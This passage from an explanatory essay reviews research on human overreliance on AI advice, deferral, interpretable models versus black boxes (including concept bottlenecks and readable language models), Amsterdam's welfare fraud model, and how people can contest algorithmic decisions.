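They attribute the benefit to radiologists becoming better at spotting GPT-4's errors, but their figures only partly support this. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning adopted a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time. With a plain answer, the rate was between 25.0% and 30.6%, depending on whether the short accompanying text was correct. With the list of five, the rate was much higher, at 63.3% to 80.0%, perhaps because a list looks complete and discourages people from considering other diagnoses.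 So a hospital choosing between the formats has some reason to avoid the list, but little evidence that reasoning reduces overreliance compared with a plain answer.

### When the model withholds its answer

Deferral hides a model's doubtful outputs, which should prevent people from relying on them too much. Researchers have mostly evaluated it by simulation, collecting answers from people and a model separately and then calculating what would happen if the model handed its uncertain cases to people. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues, 2023) compared doctors and a model on chest x-rays for a severe lung condition. Doctors were more accurate than the model on the x-rays where it was unsure ($r$ exceeds $m$ at low scores), so a system that deferred those cases to doctors did better than either alone.

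Such calculations assume that a doctor who knows the model has deferred will decide as if there were no model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians and the same three lung and heart conditions as in the earlier trial. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all of the model's predictions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The table covers only the predictions the system selected for withholding.

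| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Wrong predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about the level without AI. But clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions, and significantly more than without AI. Overall accuracy was still lower than without AI, at 55% against 62%, though the difference was not significant. For these patients, a missed treatment may well do more harm than an unneeded one.

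Clinicians may have taken the missing pneumonia prediction as a hint that the patient didn't have pneumonia, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it wasn't one. Or the predictions still shown, such as the one for heart failure, may have drawn their attention away from pneumonia. The second explanation would not apply to a loan decision, where the model makes only one prediction. Deferral did reduce the harm from wrong outputs in an earlier conservation experiment by Bondi and colleagues, which also had a single prediction per case.

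Familiarity with decision-support tools may also help. Among the 78 clinicians who had used one before, the rate of missed treatments was only 2 points higher with deferral than without AI, compared with 13 points higher among the others. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience with such tools may not be the cause.

The experiment gave deferral an advantage because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. The system therefore hid every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones for realism. A system that relies on confidence scores would still show wrong predictions that had high scores.

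In the earlier bank example, deferring 100 doubtful cases to reviewers reduced mistakes only if they got no more than 40 wrong. The clinicians in this experiment were wrong 38% of the time without AI and 45% of the time when the model deferred to them. If loan officers reacted the same way, a bank that had measured their accuracy without a model would expect deferral to reduce mistakes slightly, but it would increase them.

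The best evidence for letting a score direct people's attention comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast cancer screening trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two methods of screening. In one, an AI risk score determined whether one radiologist or two read a woman's mammogram, and the system marked suspicious areas. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram. Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI system and 5.0 without it, and that the system reduced reading work by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common with the system. The trial did not separate the effect of the score from that of the marks, and it did not measure deaths. But it took place in ordinary practice, unlike most of the other experiments here, and a person still read every image.

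Deferral also depends on reviewers staying good at the cases they receive. In one study that Sánchez reviews, doctors who had begun to use AI routinely in colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. Other things may have changed over the same period, so the drop is a warning sign rather than proof that using AI weakened the doctors' skills.

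### Readers of a readable model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people who can follow a whole model notice when it goes wrong. In a series of experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two features or eight. Some could see how much each feature added to the price, while others saw only the inputs and the predicted price.

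People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output for a new apartment, so they understood it. But they followed its predictions no more closely than other participants did. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see its workings were less likely to correct for it. The researchers suspect information overload, because people busy with the numbers may not have noticed how odd the apartment was.

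This seriously weakens the claim that readable models protect against errors at the moment of decision. It matters less for the asthma example, because the specialists had time to examine each pattern before any hospital used the model, and enough medical knowledge to recognise a dangerous one. Participants in the apartment experiments had neither, and an experienced estate agent might have done better. But a loan officer with half an hour per applicant is in some ways closer to those participants than to the specialists. The benefit of a readable model may therefore depend largely on what people do with it before it goes into use.

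### Cheap checks

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations often fail to help because they improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. For example, finding the way out of a maze can take minutes, but following a path already drawn takes seconds, and a path that goes through a wall is obviously wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) used mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* and found that explanations reduced overreliance when the mazes were hard, but not when people could solve them with little effort.

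A simple formula shows how scores and explanations might work together. Let $p$ be the probability that the output is wrong, $s$ the probability that a check would reveal the error, $L$ the cost of a wrong decision and $c$ the cost of the check. Then checking is worthwhile if

$$p\,s\,L>c$$

A calibrated score gives the reviewer the probability that an output is correct, while a good explanation makes a check more likely to find an error or reduces the cost of checking. Suppose a wrong decision costs €1,000 and a check always finds the error. Checking then saves an average of €100 for an output scored at 0.9 and €400 for one scored at 0.6. If a check costs €200, the reviewer should check only the second output. An explanation that cut the cost to €50 would make both worth checking.

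The experiments are a rough test of this account. The table shows how much accuracy changed when people saw an explanation as well as the model's answer.

| Task and explanation | Change in accuracy | What the reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Logic questions, model's written reasons | +24.0 points | Each step against the text of the question |
| Radiology cases, step-by-step reasons | +7.2 points | Each step against the scan and description |
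| Melanoma, second study | +2.8 points | Whether the outlined feature is there |
| Respiratory failure, biased model, heat map | +2.2 points | Whether the model looked at the lungs |
| Respiratory failure, sound model, heat map | +1.5 points | Whether the model looked at the lungs |
| Melanoma, first study | +0.9 points | Whether the outlined features are there |
| Brain scans, heat map | +0.8 points | Where the model looked |
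| Visual puzzles, reasons or heat map | −1.0 points | Little, without solving the puzzle again |

The order is roughly what the account predicts. Written reasons helped most where the evidence was also written and students could compare the two line by line. On the visual puzzles, students had to turn sentences about shapes back into pictures, which is almost as much work as solving the puzzle. Heat maps helped little, and a doctor who is given one can still confirm a diagnosis only by reading the scan as usual.

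But the tasks differed in many other ways, including the models and the participants' expertise, and only the logic questions and the second melanoma study provide fairly clear evidence of a gain from the explanation itself. The radiology figure partly reflects better diagnoses from GPT-4. The first melanoma study doesn't fit the account well, because dermatologists can see at a glance whether a mole has white lines. It may be that this check is quick but not very informative, since a harmless mole can have the feature too, so both $c$ and $s$ are low in the formula.

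The result for the biased pneumonia model is harder to explain away. Clinicians followed its prediction even though they could easily see that the highlighted area was bone, which was a strong reason to ignore it. People seem to find it harder to check whether the reason behind a prediction is good than whether the prediction is right, perhaps because spotting a bad reason doesn't tell them the right answer.

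Loan officers can rarely check the model's prediction, because nobody can look up whether an applicant will repay. An explanation can still direct them to facts they can check. If it lists a missed payment in March, the officer can ask for the bank statement and may find that the payment arrived on time. Such checks would catch errors like the wrong answer on Glenn Rodríguez's parole form, but they would not help an officer notice that the model gives too much weight to a payment the applicant did miss.

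## Whether a readable model costs accuracy

Rudin and the inventors of LIME agree that a readable model may be better when it predicts as well as a black box, so much of their dispute is about how often that happens. On tables of facts about people, readable models are usually almost as accurate as the best black boxes. They tend to lose more accuracy on photographs, and nobody has built a readable language model that competes with the leading ones.

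### The Rashomon set

A lender's data rarely single out one best model. Usually many different models predict about equally well, and researchers call them the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, define it as

$$\mathcal R=\{h\in\mathcal H:\ \ell(h)\le(1+\varepsilon)\,\ell(h^*)\}$$

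Here $\mathcal H$ is the collection of models under consideration, $\ell(h)$ is the share of cases that model $h$ gets wrong, $h^*$ is the best model and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. If the best model is wrong on 30% of cases and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the set contains every model that is wrong on at most 31.5%. A larger set is more likely to include a model people can read.

Noise, the unpredictable part of outcomes, helps to make the set large. Suppose a simple rule and the best possible model disagree about one applicant in ten. If outcomes were completely predictable, the simple rule would be wrong about all of those applicants, and its accuracy would be ten percentage points lower than the best model's. If each of them instead has a 60% chance of repaying, the best model predicts "repay" and is right 60% of the time, while the simple rule is right 40% of the time. The simple rule's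 accuracy over all applicants is then only two percentage points lower (0.1 × 0.2).

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), Semenova and colleagues explain how noise also affects which models developers choose. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to the next, so complicated models are more likely to fit accidents in the training data. Developers respond by restricting themselves to simpler models. As a collection of models becomes more complex, the number of bad models grows exponentially faster than the number of good ones, so a simpler collection has a larger share of good models.

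In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin says the argument holds only if there is enough noise and the simpler models can approximate the complicated ones reasonably well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives an example where the argument fails, in which a complicated function determines every outcome exactly. Loan repayment, rearrests and heart attacks are far from this case because much of what determines them happens after the prediction. Identifying a bird's species from a clear photograph is much closer to it.

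According to the theory, a simple and accurate model is likely to exist but not guaranteed, and a mathematically simple model may be too complicated for a loan officer to understand. Developers still have to build both a simple model and a complex one and compare their accuracy.

### Comparisons on tables

Most comparisons use the AUC (area under the curve), also called the AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome, such as a heart attack, gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The table compares a linear model, an additive model (one curve per feature, sometimes with terms for pairs of features) and a black box.

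| Data | Linear | Additive | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.927 |
| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.898 | 0.890 |
| Credit card fraud | 0.979 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Past heart attack, US survey | 0.841 | 0.843 | 0.844 |
| Average of eight datasets | 0.883 | 0.900 | 0.917 |

The first three rows come from Liyanage and Thayasivam, who took them from the documentation of InterpretML, the software package for explainable boosting machines, so the source is not neutral. When they trained the additive model themselves, they got 0.929, 0.887 and 0.983. They replicated the results for income and fraud, but the model's lead on heart disease may be due to chance in a small dataset.

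The survey result is stronger, because Bin Tareaf and colleagues decided in advance that an AUC difference of less than 0.005 wouldn't matter, and tested ten models under the same rules. With all 39 features, every model had an AUC between 0.891 and 0.893. Two of the features leaked the outcome, because a diagnosis of heart disease or a chest scan often follows a heart attack. Removing them lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, more than ten times the remaining difference between the best and worst models. A hospital that compared published AUCs without checking the features could easily mistake the effect of such a leak for evidence that a black box is more accurate.

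In a 2023 comparison, Wang and colleagues found that readable models could predict reoffending as well as black boxes (cited in Laub, Pho and Wong, 2025, *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*). Laub, Pho and Wong found that an additive model made of small neural networks outperformed both traditional methods and black boxes in most of their insurance tests.

Black boxes did better in the bottom row of the table. In September 2026, Selbæk and Hammer reported an average AUC of 0.917 for four kinds of black box and 0.900 for an additive model. Out of 1,000 random pairs of cases, the black boxes would put about 17 more in the right order. A predictor they built by adding up average SHAP values reached 0.895.

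They argue from these figures that a black box with explanations is a good combination, because the user gets the more accurate predictions and the explanations contain nearly as much information about the outcome as the readable model does. They also prove that when features are independent, adding up partial dependence curves (the average prediction as one feature changes) gives the best possible additive summary of the black box. They estimate that with the correlations typical of real tables, using the curves unadjusted lowers the summary's accuracy by only 1% to 2%. They accept that these results don't establish whether people could audit or contest a decision.

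Selbæk and Hammer attribute the black box's advantage to combinations of features, which additive explanations can't convey. A bank that followed their advice would therefore explain the part of the model that a readable one could have supplied, but not the part that justified choosing a black box. The SHAP-based predictor also reproduced only about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' outputs, and building it took hundreds of explanations, whereas an officer usually sees one.

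The comparison may also overstate the cost of readability, because the additive model had no pairs of features. An explainable boosting machine can include pairs and might have recovered some of the 0.017. Only three of the eight datasets were medical, and none concerned lending. (Selbæk and Hammer left out a credit dataset because most of its columns were yes-or-no facts, which are useless for comparing the explanation methods they were testing.)

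Other evidence suggests that readable models are sometimes less accurate. *XNNTab* (2025) compared models on seven datasets by macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives every class equal weight. XGBoost, a black box made of many decision trees, beat the best readable model on six datasets, by 0.004 to 0.064. The choice of readable model made a much bigger difference on one dataset, where logistic regression scored 0.358, a decision tree 0.932 and XGBoost 0.974. Someone who tried only logistic regression there could wrongly conclude that the problem needed a black box.

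Finding a good readable model takes effort, though. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that methods designed to keep the model short took significantly longer to train. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best at predicting quantities.

Another way to get a readable model is to copy a black box. In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) trained neural networks on three medical datasets and then evolved sets of rules to imitate them. The rules sometimes predicted better than the network, particularly for patients with unusually high or low measurements. This supports Rudin's point that a good enough explanation could replace the black box. However, the networks had hidden layers of only 32 and 16 neurons, so they may have been unusually easy to copy.

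### Foundation models for tables

Developers traditionally train a new model for each table. A tabular foundation model is a large network trained on many other tables. It takes the lender's past cases as part of its input and predicts outcomes for new cases without further training.

On the heart attack survey, TabICL and TabPFN v2 were little or no more accurate than the explainable boosting machine, which scored 0.8430. TabICL scored 0.8440 using all 265,240 training records, and TabPFN v2 scored 0.8395 using samples of 10,000 records. TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor to make predictions for 88,413 people, while the boosting machine took a tenth of a second.

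*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) modifies TabICL itself to make it more readable. The resulting model, KernelICL, makes each prediction a weighted average of known outcomes, so a reviewer can see which past cases counted and by how much. Across 55 datasets, its best version averaged about 82.9% accuracy, compared with 83.3% for the full TabICL. But KernelICL is only partly readable, because a network that people can't follow computes which past cases are similar. A loan officer would learn that an earlier borrower counted heavily but not why.

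### Images

A photograph has no columns labelled "income" or "age", so designers have to give a readable model something else meaningful to work with. A prototype network uses parts of example pictures, such as the striped wing of one bird, which it stores during training. Given a new picture, it compares every region with each stored part, keeps the best match for each part and adds up the matches in favour of each species. The reader sees each stored part beside the region it matched. But an ordinary neural network calculates the similarity, and it may match the two on colour when the reader thinks it matched them on shape.

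Concept bottleneck models use words instead. One part of the network, $\phi$, turns the picture $x$ into scores $c$ for named concepts, and another part, $\psi$, predicts the answer $y$ from those scores:

$$x\ \xrightarrow{\ \phi\ }\ c\ \xrightarrow{\ \psi\ }\ y$$

If $\psi$ is linear, a reader can see how much "yellow legs" and "blue wings" each added to the score for "barn swallow". The first step, from pixels to concepts, remains a black box.

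*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) explains that the concepts also limit accuracy, because all the information the model uses must pass through them. If the list gives two species the same legs, wings and beak, the model can't tell them apart. Many designs therefore add a side channel that carries further information from the picture straight to the answer, which makes the model more accurate but less readable.

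*Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) reports results on a standard dataset of pictures of 200 bird species. An ordinary network was right 81.7% of the time. A concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers rather than a single score, did equally well at 81.8%. LICEM, a variant with a more readable final step, was right 70.4% of the time, and a method that produces logical rules only 19.8%. The designs that were easiest to read were therefore less accurate on this task, although the concept embedding model lost no accuracy.

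### Concepts that carry hidden information

A model may also use its concepts to pass on information that their names don't suggest, which researchers call leakage. For example, if "yellow legs" scores 0.71 for one species and 0.74 for another, a reader would take both to mean "probably yellow", but the final step can use the difference to identify the species. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model that classifies people as male or female encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Leakage doesn't lower accuracy, so ordinary testing won't reveal it.

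Information leakage in concept bottleneck models can be severe. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, cite an experiment in which researchers replaced the concepts with random words and got similar accuracy. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that training a score to predict a concept doesn't stop it from encoding other things. They add a penalty for any information beyond the concept itself. But *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that some models lose a great deal of accuracy when the bottleneck is enforced and they can use only their concepts.

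De Santis and colleagues try to reduce both problems by starting from concepts that a trained network already uses. They find candidate concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first one's internal activity into separate features. GPT-4.1 names each feature based on ten pictures that strongly activate it and ten that don't. It also labels up to about 1,000 pictures per concept by whether they show the concept. Finally, the researchers train a new layer to recognise the concepts and a linear model to predict the answer from them.

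MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* describes models limited to five concepts per prediction, which leaves less room for leakage. They were more accurate than earlier concept models on birds and skin lesions, but De Santis said that black boxes still did better. The concept names are another weakness because they are GPT-4.1's guesses about what each feature means. The researchers call the names hypotheses, so they train the new layer on labelled pictures instead of using the features directly.

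Leakage may be avoidable. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes tests on small pictures, including one that shuffles the concepts, after which a model that relies on their meaning should do no better than guessing. A new design showed no leakage in these tests, while an older one leaked strongly because its final step predicted the answer from the exact sizes of the concept scores. A hospital buying a concept model could ask for this kind of test.

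### Language models

No language model that people can read as a whole comes close to the leading systems. Attempts to build one in 2025 and 2026 show roughly how much performance a model currently loses by being readable.

The most readable models come from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights (the numbers that connect one part of the network to another) to be zero. They kept only the largest weights after every training step, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance. The remaining circuit was on average about 16 times smaller than the circuit for the same task in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

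One task was to close a quotation with the right mark, single or double. The complete circuit had nine connections. One neuron detected that a quotation had opened, another recorded which mark opened it, and a later step copied that record to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines whether to close one list or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists, because they dilute the average. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers could work out where the model would fail because they knew the rule it used, whereas a local explanation rarely shows how a model will behave in other cases.

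But weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the best systems. Working out a single circuit took about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the non-zero weights can be understood individually, which may help automate this work. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey, it is still hard to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

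Guide Labs, a company, gave up some readability to build a much larger model. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model with a layer of concepts just before its output. To train it, they built a library of more than 33,000 concepts. The score for each possible next piece of text is an exact sum of contributions from known concepts, unnamed features and a remainder. A user can see which concepts raised a word's score and can reduce a concept's contribution to change the output.

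Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. That comparison mixes the effect of the concepts with the effect of less training. The company's series of smaller models, trained with and without the concept layer, is a better test. Over a thousandfold range of computation, the models with the layer performed slightly worse, and the gap didn't grow as computation increased.

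The results are encouraging, but the layer explains only the last step. An ordinary transformer still determines which concepts apply, so someone who saw that the concept "financial risk" had favoured a refusal wouldn't know what in the application had triggered it. The model does include a separate method for tracing an output to words in the prompt. Because the model also uses unnamed features and a remainder, the named concepts may influence the output less than they appear to, as happens in concept models for images.

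### Hybrids

A developer can use readable rules for some cases and a black box for the rest. Jabbar Zare and colleagues give an example for predicting reoffending. The rules predict no new offence for people aged 30 or over with three or fewer earlier crimes, and a new offence for people aged 24 to 30 with more than five. A random forest decides every other case.

The share of cases that the rules decide is the model's transparency. If the rules decide 60% of cases and get 25% of them wrong, and the black box gets 35% of the others wrong, the overall error rate is

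$$0.6\times0.25+0.4\times0.35=0.29$$

The developer can raise the transparency by adding rules until the errors become unacceptable. This design resembles deferral, except that the difficult cases go to a black box instead of a person. The rules will often handle the easy cases, so the model is least readable on the difficult ones, where a reviewer is most likely to need help.

The model may also leave particular groups without readable decisions. None of the rules in the example applies to anyone under 24, so the random forest makes the prediction for every defendant that young. Jabbar Zare and colleagues measure this as the difference between the highest and lowest shares of readable decisions across groups. If the rules covered 70% of people over 30 and nobody under 24, the difference would be 70 percentage points. They found large differences in real data when the rules and the random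 forest were both in regular use. Limiting the difference during training reduced it considerably, with little effect on accuracy.

A Rashomon set can contain many hybrids that are about equally accurate but use the black box for different people. A defendant might get a readable decision from half of these hybrids and an unreadable one from the other half, so which he gets would depend on the developer's arbitrary choice of hybrid.

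### Amsterdam's welfare model

A readable model can be as accurate as a black box and still treat people unfairly. Amsterdam tested a readable model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate. The city said in the Dutch government's algorithm register that the system would show which data had led to each result. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* confirms that it was an explainable boosting machine. It used 15 features, none of them gender, nationality or ethnic background, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

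The city first ran the model on past applications, without consequences for the applicants, and had experts check the people it flagged. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the share of people wrongly flagged (the middle row), because a needless investigation can be distressing. By that measure the model was unfair to people without Dutch citizenship, who were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. By the share of flags that were mistaken (the bottom row), it was unfair to Dutch citizens. The middle row is the top row multiplied by the bottom row, so if the model kept flagging each group at its current rate, equalising the middle row would widen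 the gap in the bottom row. Reading the model's curves can't settle which measure a city should equalise.

Developers then weighted the training cases by nationality, which removed most of the difference. In 2023 the city tested the new model on live applications. (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August, while the city's register lists it as April to July.) The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Investigations mostly increased, though the aim was to reduce them, and the model was hardly better than staff at finding applications that deserved one. The city shelved it that November. According to a report republished by the Pulitzer Center, officials had followed the emerging advice on best practice and spent a lot of time and money.

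Anyone with access could read how the model scored an applicant, but the causes of the failure lay largely outside the formula. The city had trained the model on past investigations, whose labels depended on the judgement of individual staff. More than half of those cases were labelled worth investigating, whereas staff normally flagged about 7% of welfare recipients. That probably explains why the model flagged too many people, and a higher threshold would have helped. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The city discovered the reversal by counting mistakes in each group, which it could also have done with a black box.

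Bin Tareaf and colleagues had more success in repairing a readable model, though they tested it only on survey data. At one threshold, their explainable boosting machine detected 89.0% of men's past heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's, and XGBoost had almost the same problem. Across repeated runs, editing the readable model's curves and adjusting its starting value for each sex reduced the average gap from 12.8 points to 1.0. Setting separate thresholds for men and women reduced XGBoost's gap to 1.1 points, so reducing the gap didn't require a readable model. Readability did help explain why removing sex from the model's inputs still left a gap of 4.3 points, because the fitted model showed that the effect of sex was linked to age, general health and smoking.

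## What people and regulators need in order to contest a decision

Being able to read a model doesn't by itself help someone who was wrongly classified. A refused loan applicant may accept the refusal as correct and want to know what to change before she applies again. Researchers call this aim recourse. Or she may believe she would have repaid the loan and want evidence that will get the bank to reverse its decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) calls this second aim contestability and argues that researchers have neglected it.

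People need different information to contest a decision than to get a better one later. "Pay off £1,000 of debt" is useful advice to an applicant who owes the money, but not to one whose file contains somebody else's debt. Good recourse should also make the applicant more likely to repay, not merely raise her score.

### What it means for a decision to be wrong

Let $y$ be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. Let $p(x)$ be the true share of people with her features $x$ who repay, and $\tau$ the share that the bank requires before it will lend. The bank knows neither $y$ nor $p$. It has a model's estimate $\hat p$ and a file $\tilde x$ that may contain mistakes. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish three decisions, where 1 means approval:

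$$d^*=y,\qquad d(x)=\mathbf 1[p(x)>\tau],\qquad \hat d(\tilde x)=\mathbf 1[\hat p(\tilde x)>\tau]$$

The bank would make the decision $d^*$ if it could see the future, and $d$ if it knew the true odds for people like the applicant. It actually makes $\hat d$. The applicant can try to show that $\hat d$ differs from $d^*$ or from $d$, or she may only be able to show that the model is wrong about people similar to her. The table lists the grounds for reversing a decision from strongest to weakest.

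| Level | What the applicant has shown | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would have repaid | Facts the model ignored |
| Epistemic contestability | People with her true features repay often enough for this bank | Wrong data in her file, or equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about someone similar | A counterfactual or an anchor, plus a correct rule of thumb |
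| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's score for someone similar is off | LIME, plus a correct rule of thumb |

All of these hold the bank to its own standards, because most disputes end in negotiation rather than in court. The scheme leaves out objections to the standards themselves, such as a complaint that the bank shouldn't use an applicant's neighbourhood at all. A local explanation could be more useful for these objections, since it may show that the neighbourhood affected the decision.

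### Why explanations point only to an error nearby

The usual argument is that explanations help people contest decisions because people can compare an explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trace this argument to Selbst and Barocas (2018). For example, if an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances, something must be wrong with the model. However, the model's mistake may concern someone other than the applicant who receives the explanation.

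Their example has a single feature that runs from 0 to 1 and equals the applicant's true chance of repaying. The bank requires a chance above 0.5, and its model is badly wrong:

$$\hat p(x)=\begin{cases}2x & x<0.5\\ 2-2x & x\ge 0.5\end{cases}$$

The model approves applicants between 0.25 and 0.75, when it should approve only those above 0.5. An applicant at 0.20 gets a score of 0.40 and is refused. A counterfactual shows that she would have been approved at 0.26. She rightly objects that such similar applicants should get the same decision, but the mistake is the approval at 0.26, because the bank should have refused both.

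LIME would give the feature a weight of −2 for an applicant whose value is 0.60, although applicants with higher values are actually more likely to repay. If LIME's straight line fits the model closely enough, this weight shows that the model's scores are off (it gives her 0.80). But the model correctly approves her and everyone within 0.1 of her.

In the example for anchors, the model approves an applicant at 0.55, and the anchor is "anyone between 0.25 and 0.75 gets approved". Somebody who knows that people below 0.5 are bad risks can tell that the model is wrong about some of them, though not about her. If a correct rule covered the applicant herself and the bank decided the other way, however, its decision on her would be wrong, but she could show that without an anchor because the rule would already contradict the bank's letter.

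Freiesleben and colleagues found a real conflict of this kind in a standard dataset of 1,000 German loans. A decision tree refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME also gave loan size a positive weight. The tree was a poor model, since it was right on 68% of test cases and approving everyone would have been right on about 70%. Still, the applicant can't tell whether the mistake was the refusal at 1,344 or the approval at 1,382. The counterfactual doesn't offer useful recourse either, because borrowing 38 marks more wouldn't make anyone more likely to repay. The researchers chose the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual, so most applicants would see nothing this strange.

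These results assume that the explanation is accurate about the model and that the rule of thumb is correct, whereas the theorems in the section on local explanations depend on the explanation being uninformative. An odd explanation is still a reason to look further, and a sensible loan officer might reopen the file because of one.

### Equally good models that disagree

Suppose the bank repeats its training process 100 times, varying only choices that it has no strong reason to make one way or the other, such as the random starting point. The resulting models, a sample from the Rashomon set, perform about equally well. For one applicant, 60 of them refuse and 40 approve. If she deserves approval, 60% of the models are wrong about her, and if she doesn't, 40% are. Either way, a process that picks one of these models at random has at least a 40% chance of getting her case wrong. In general,

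$$\Pr(\hat d\neq d)\;\ge\;\min\{\Pr(\hat d=1),\,\Pr(\hat d=0)\}$$

The right-hand side can never exceed one half, so this theorem can't show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. The bound can also be low when the applicant's case is strong. If 90 of 100 models approve her and the bank happens to use one of the ten that refuse, the bound is only 10%, even though she has a much better complaint than before. Her complaint then rests on the premise that all 100 models deserve equal trust, which Freiesleben and colleagues accept unless the bank has good reason to think its own model is superior. The bank may have chosen its model because people can read it, which is a good reason to use the model but not a reason to believe its refusal.

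The bank has to choose the comparison models at random and without looking at her file. Otherwise either side could keep training models until one gave the answer it wanted. Using too few models understates disagreement. With only two, the estimate in the 60–40 case would average 24% instead of 40%.

A confidence score based on agreement among several networks comes close to this kind of evidence. A single model's score is less useful, because a score of 0.2 looks like a clear refusal even if equally good models would give 0.7.

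### Wrong data in the file

Suppose an applicant has low income and low debt, but the bank's file includes the debts of someone with the same name. Model A from the earlier example scores her at 0.2, so the bank refuses her. With the correct data, her score would be 0.5, above the threshold of 0.45. If she can prove that the debts aren't hers, the bank has to approve her or admit that it doubts its own model.

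She needs to see her file and have someone run the model again with the right data. Freiesleben and colleagues propose giving people a limited number of such queries, which they call what-if access. She needs the second run because not every error changes the outcome. A lender whose model gives 0.8 to applicants with both advantages and 0.2 to everyone else would refuse her with or without the debts. Glenn Rodríguez found the wrong answer on his parole form and could prove it was wrong, but he did not get a second run with the correct answer.

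A feature attribution method such as SHAP could help her find the mistake by listing high debt as lowering her score. But an explanation that shows only the top few features may leave out the one that is wrong, so she would still need the file.

### Facts the model ignored

A decision can also be correct given the model's data but wrong for a particular applicant. Suppose 100 applicants look identical to the model and 40 of them would repay. The bank lends only when the chance of repayment is at least 45%, so on this data it is right to refuse them all. But 20 of them have just signed permanent job contracts, which the model has no field for, and 16 of those 20 would repay. An applicant who shows the bank her contract therefore has an 80% chance of repaying, and the bank should lend to her. Approving all 20 would reduce the bank's mistakes from 40 to 28, made up of 4 defaults and 24 refusals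 of people who would have repaid.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more facts never increases the expected number of mistakes if predictions are as good as the facts allow and the decision threshold is one half, which treats false positives and false negatives as equally harmful. At other thresholds, the expected number of mistakes can rise, but the expected harm can't if the threshold reflects how harmful each kind of mistake is.

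The bank seldom knows how borrowers with new contracts repay, because it never recorded the contracts. So the applicant has to persuade an officer, who should remember that people submit only the facts that favour them. To know which facts are worth submitting, the applicant needs a complete list of the model's inputs. A readable model provides this list, but the owner of a black box could provide one too.

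### A reply on behalf of counterfactuals

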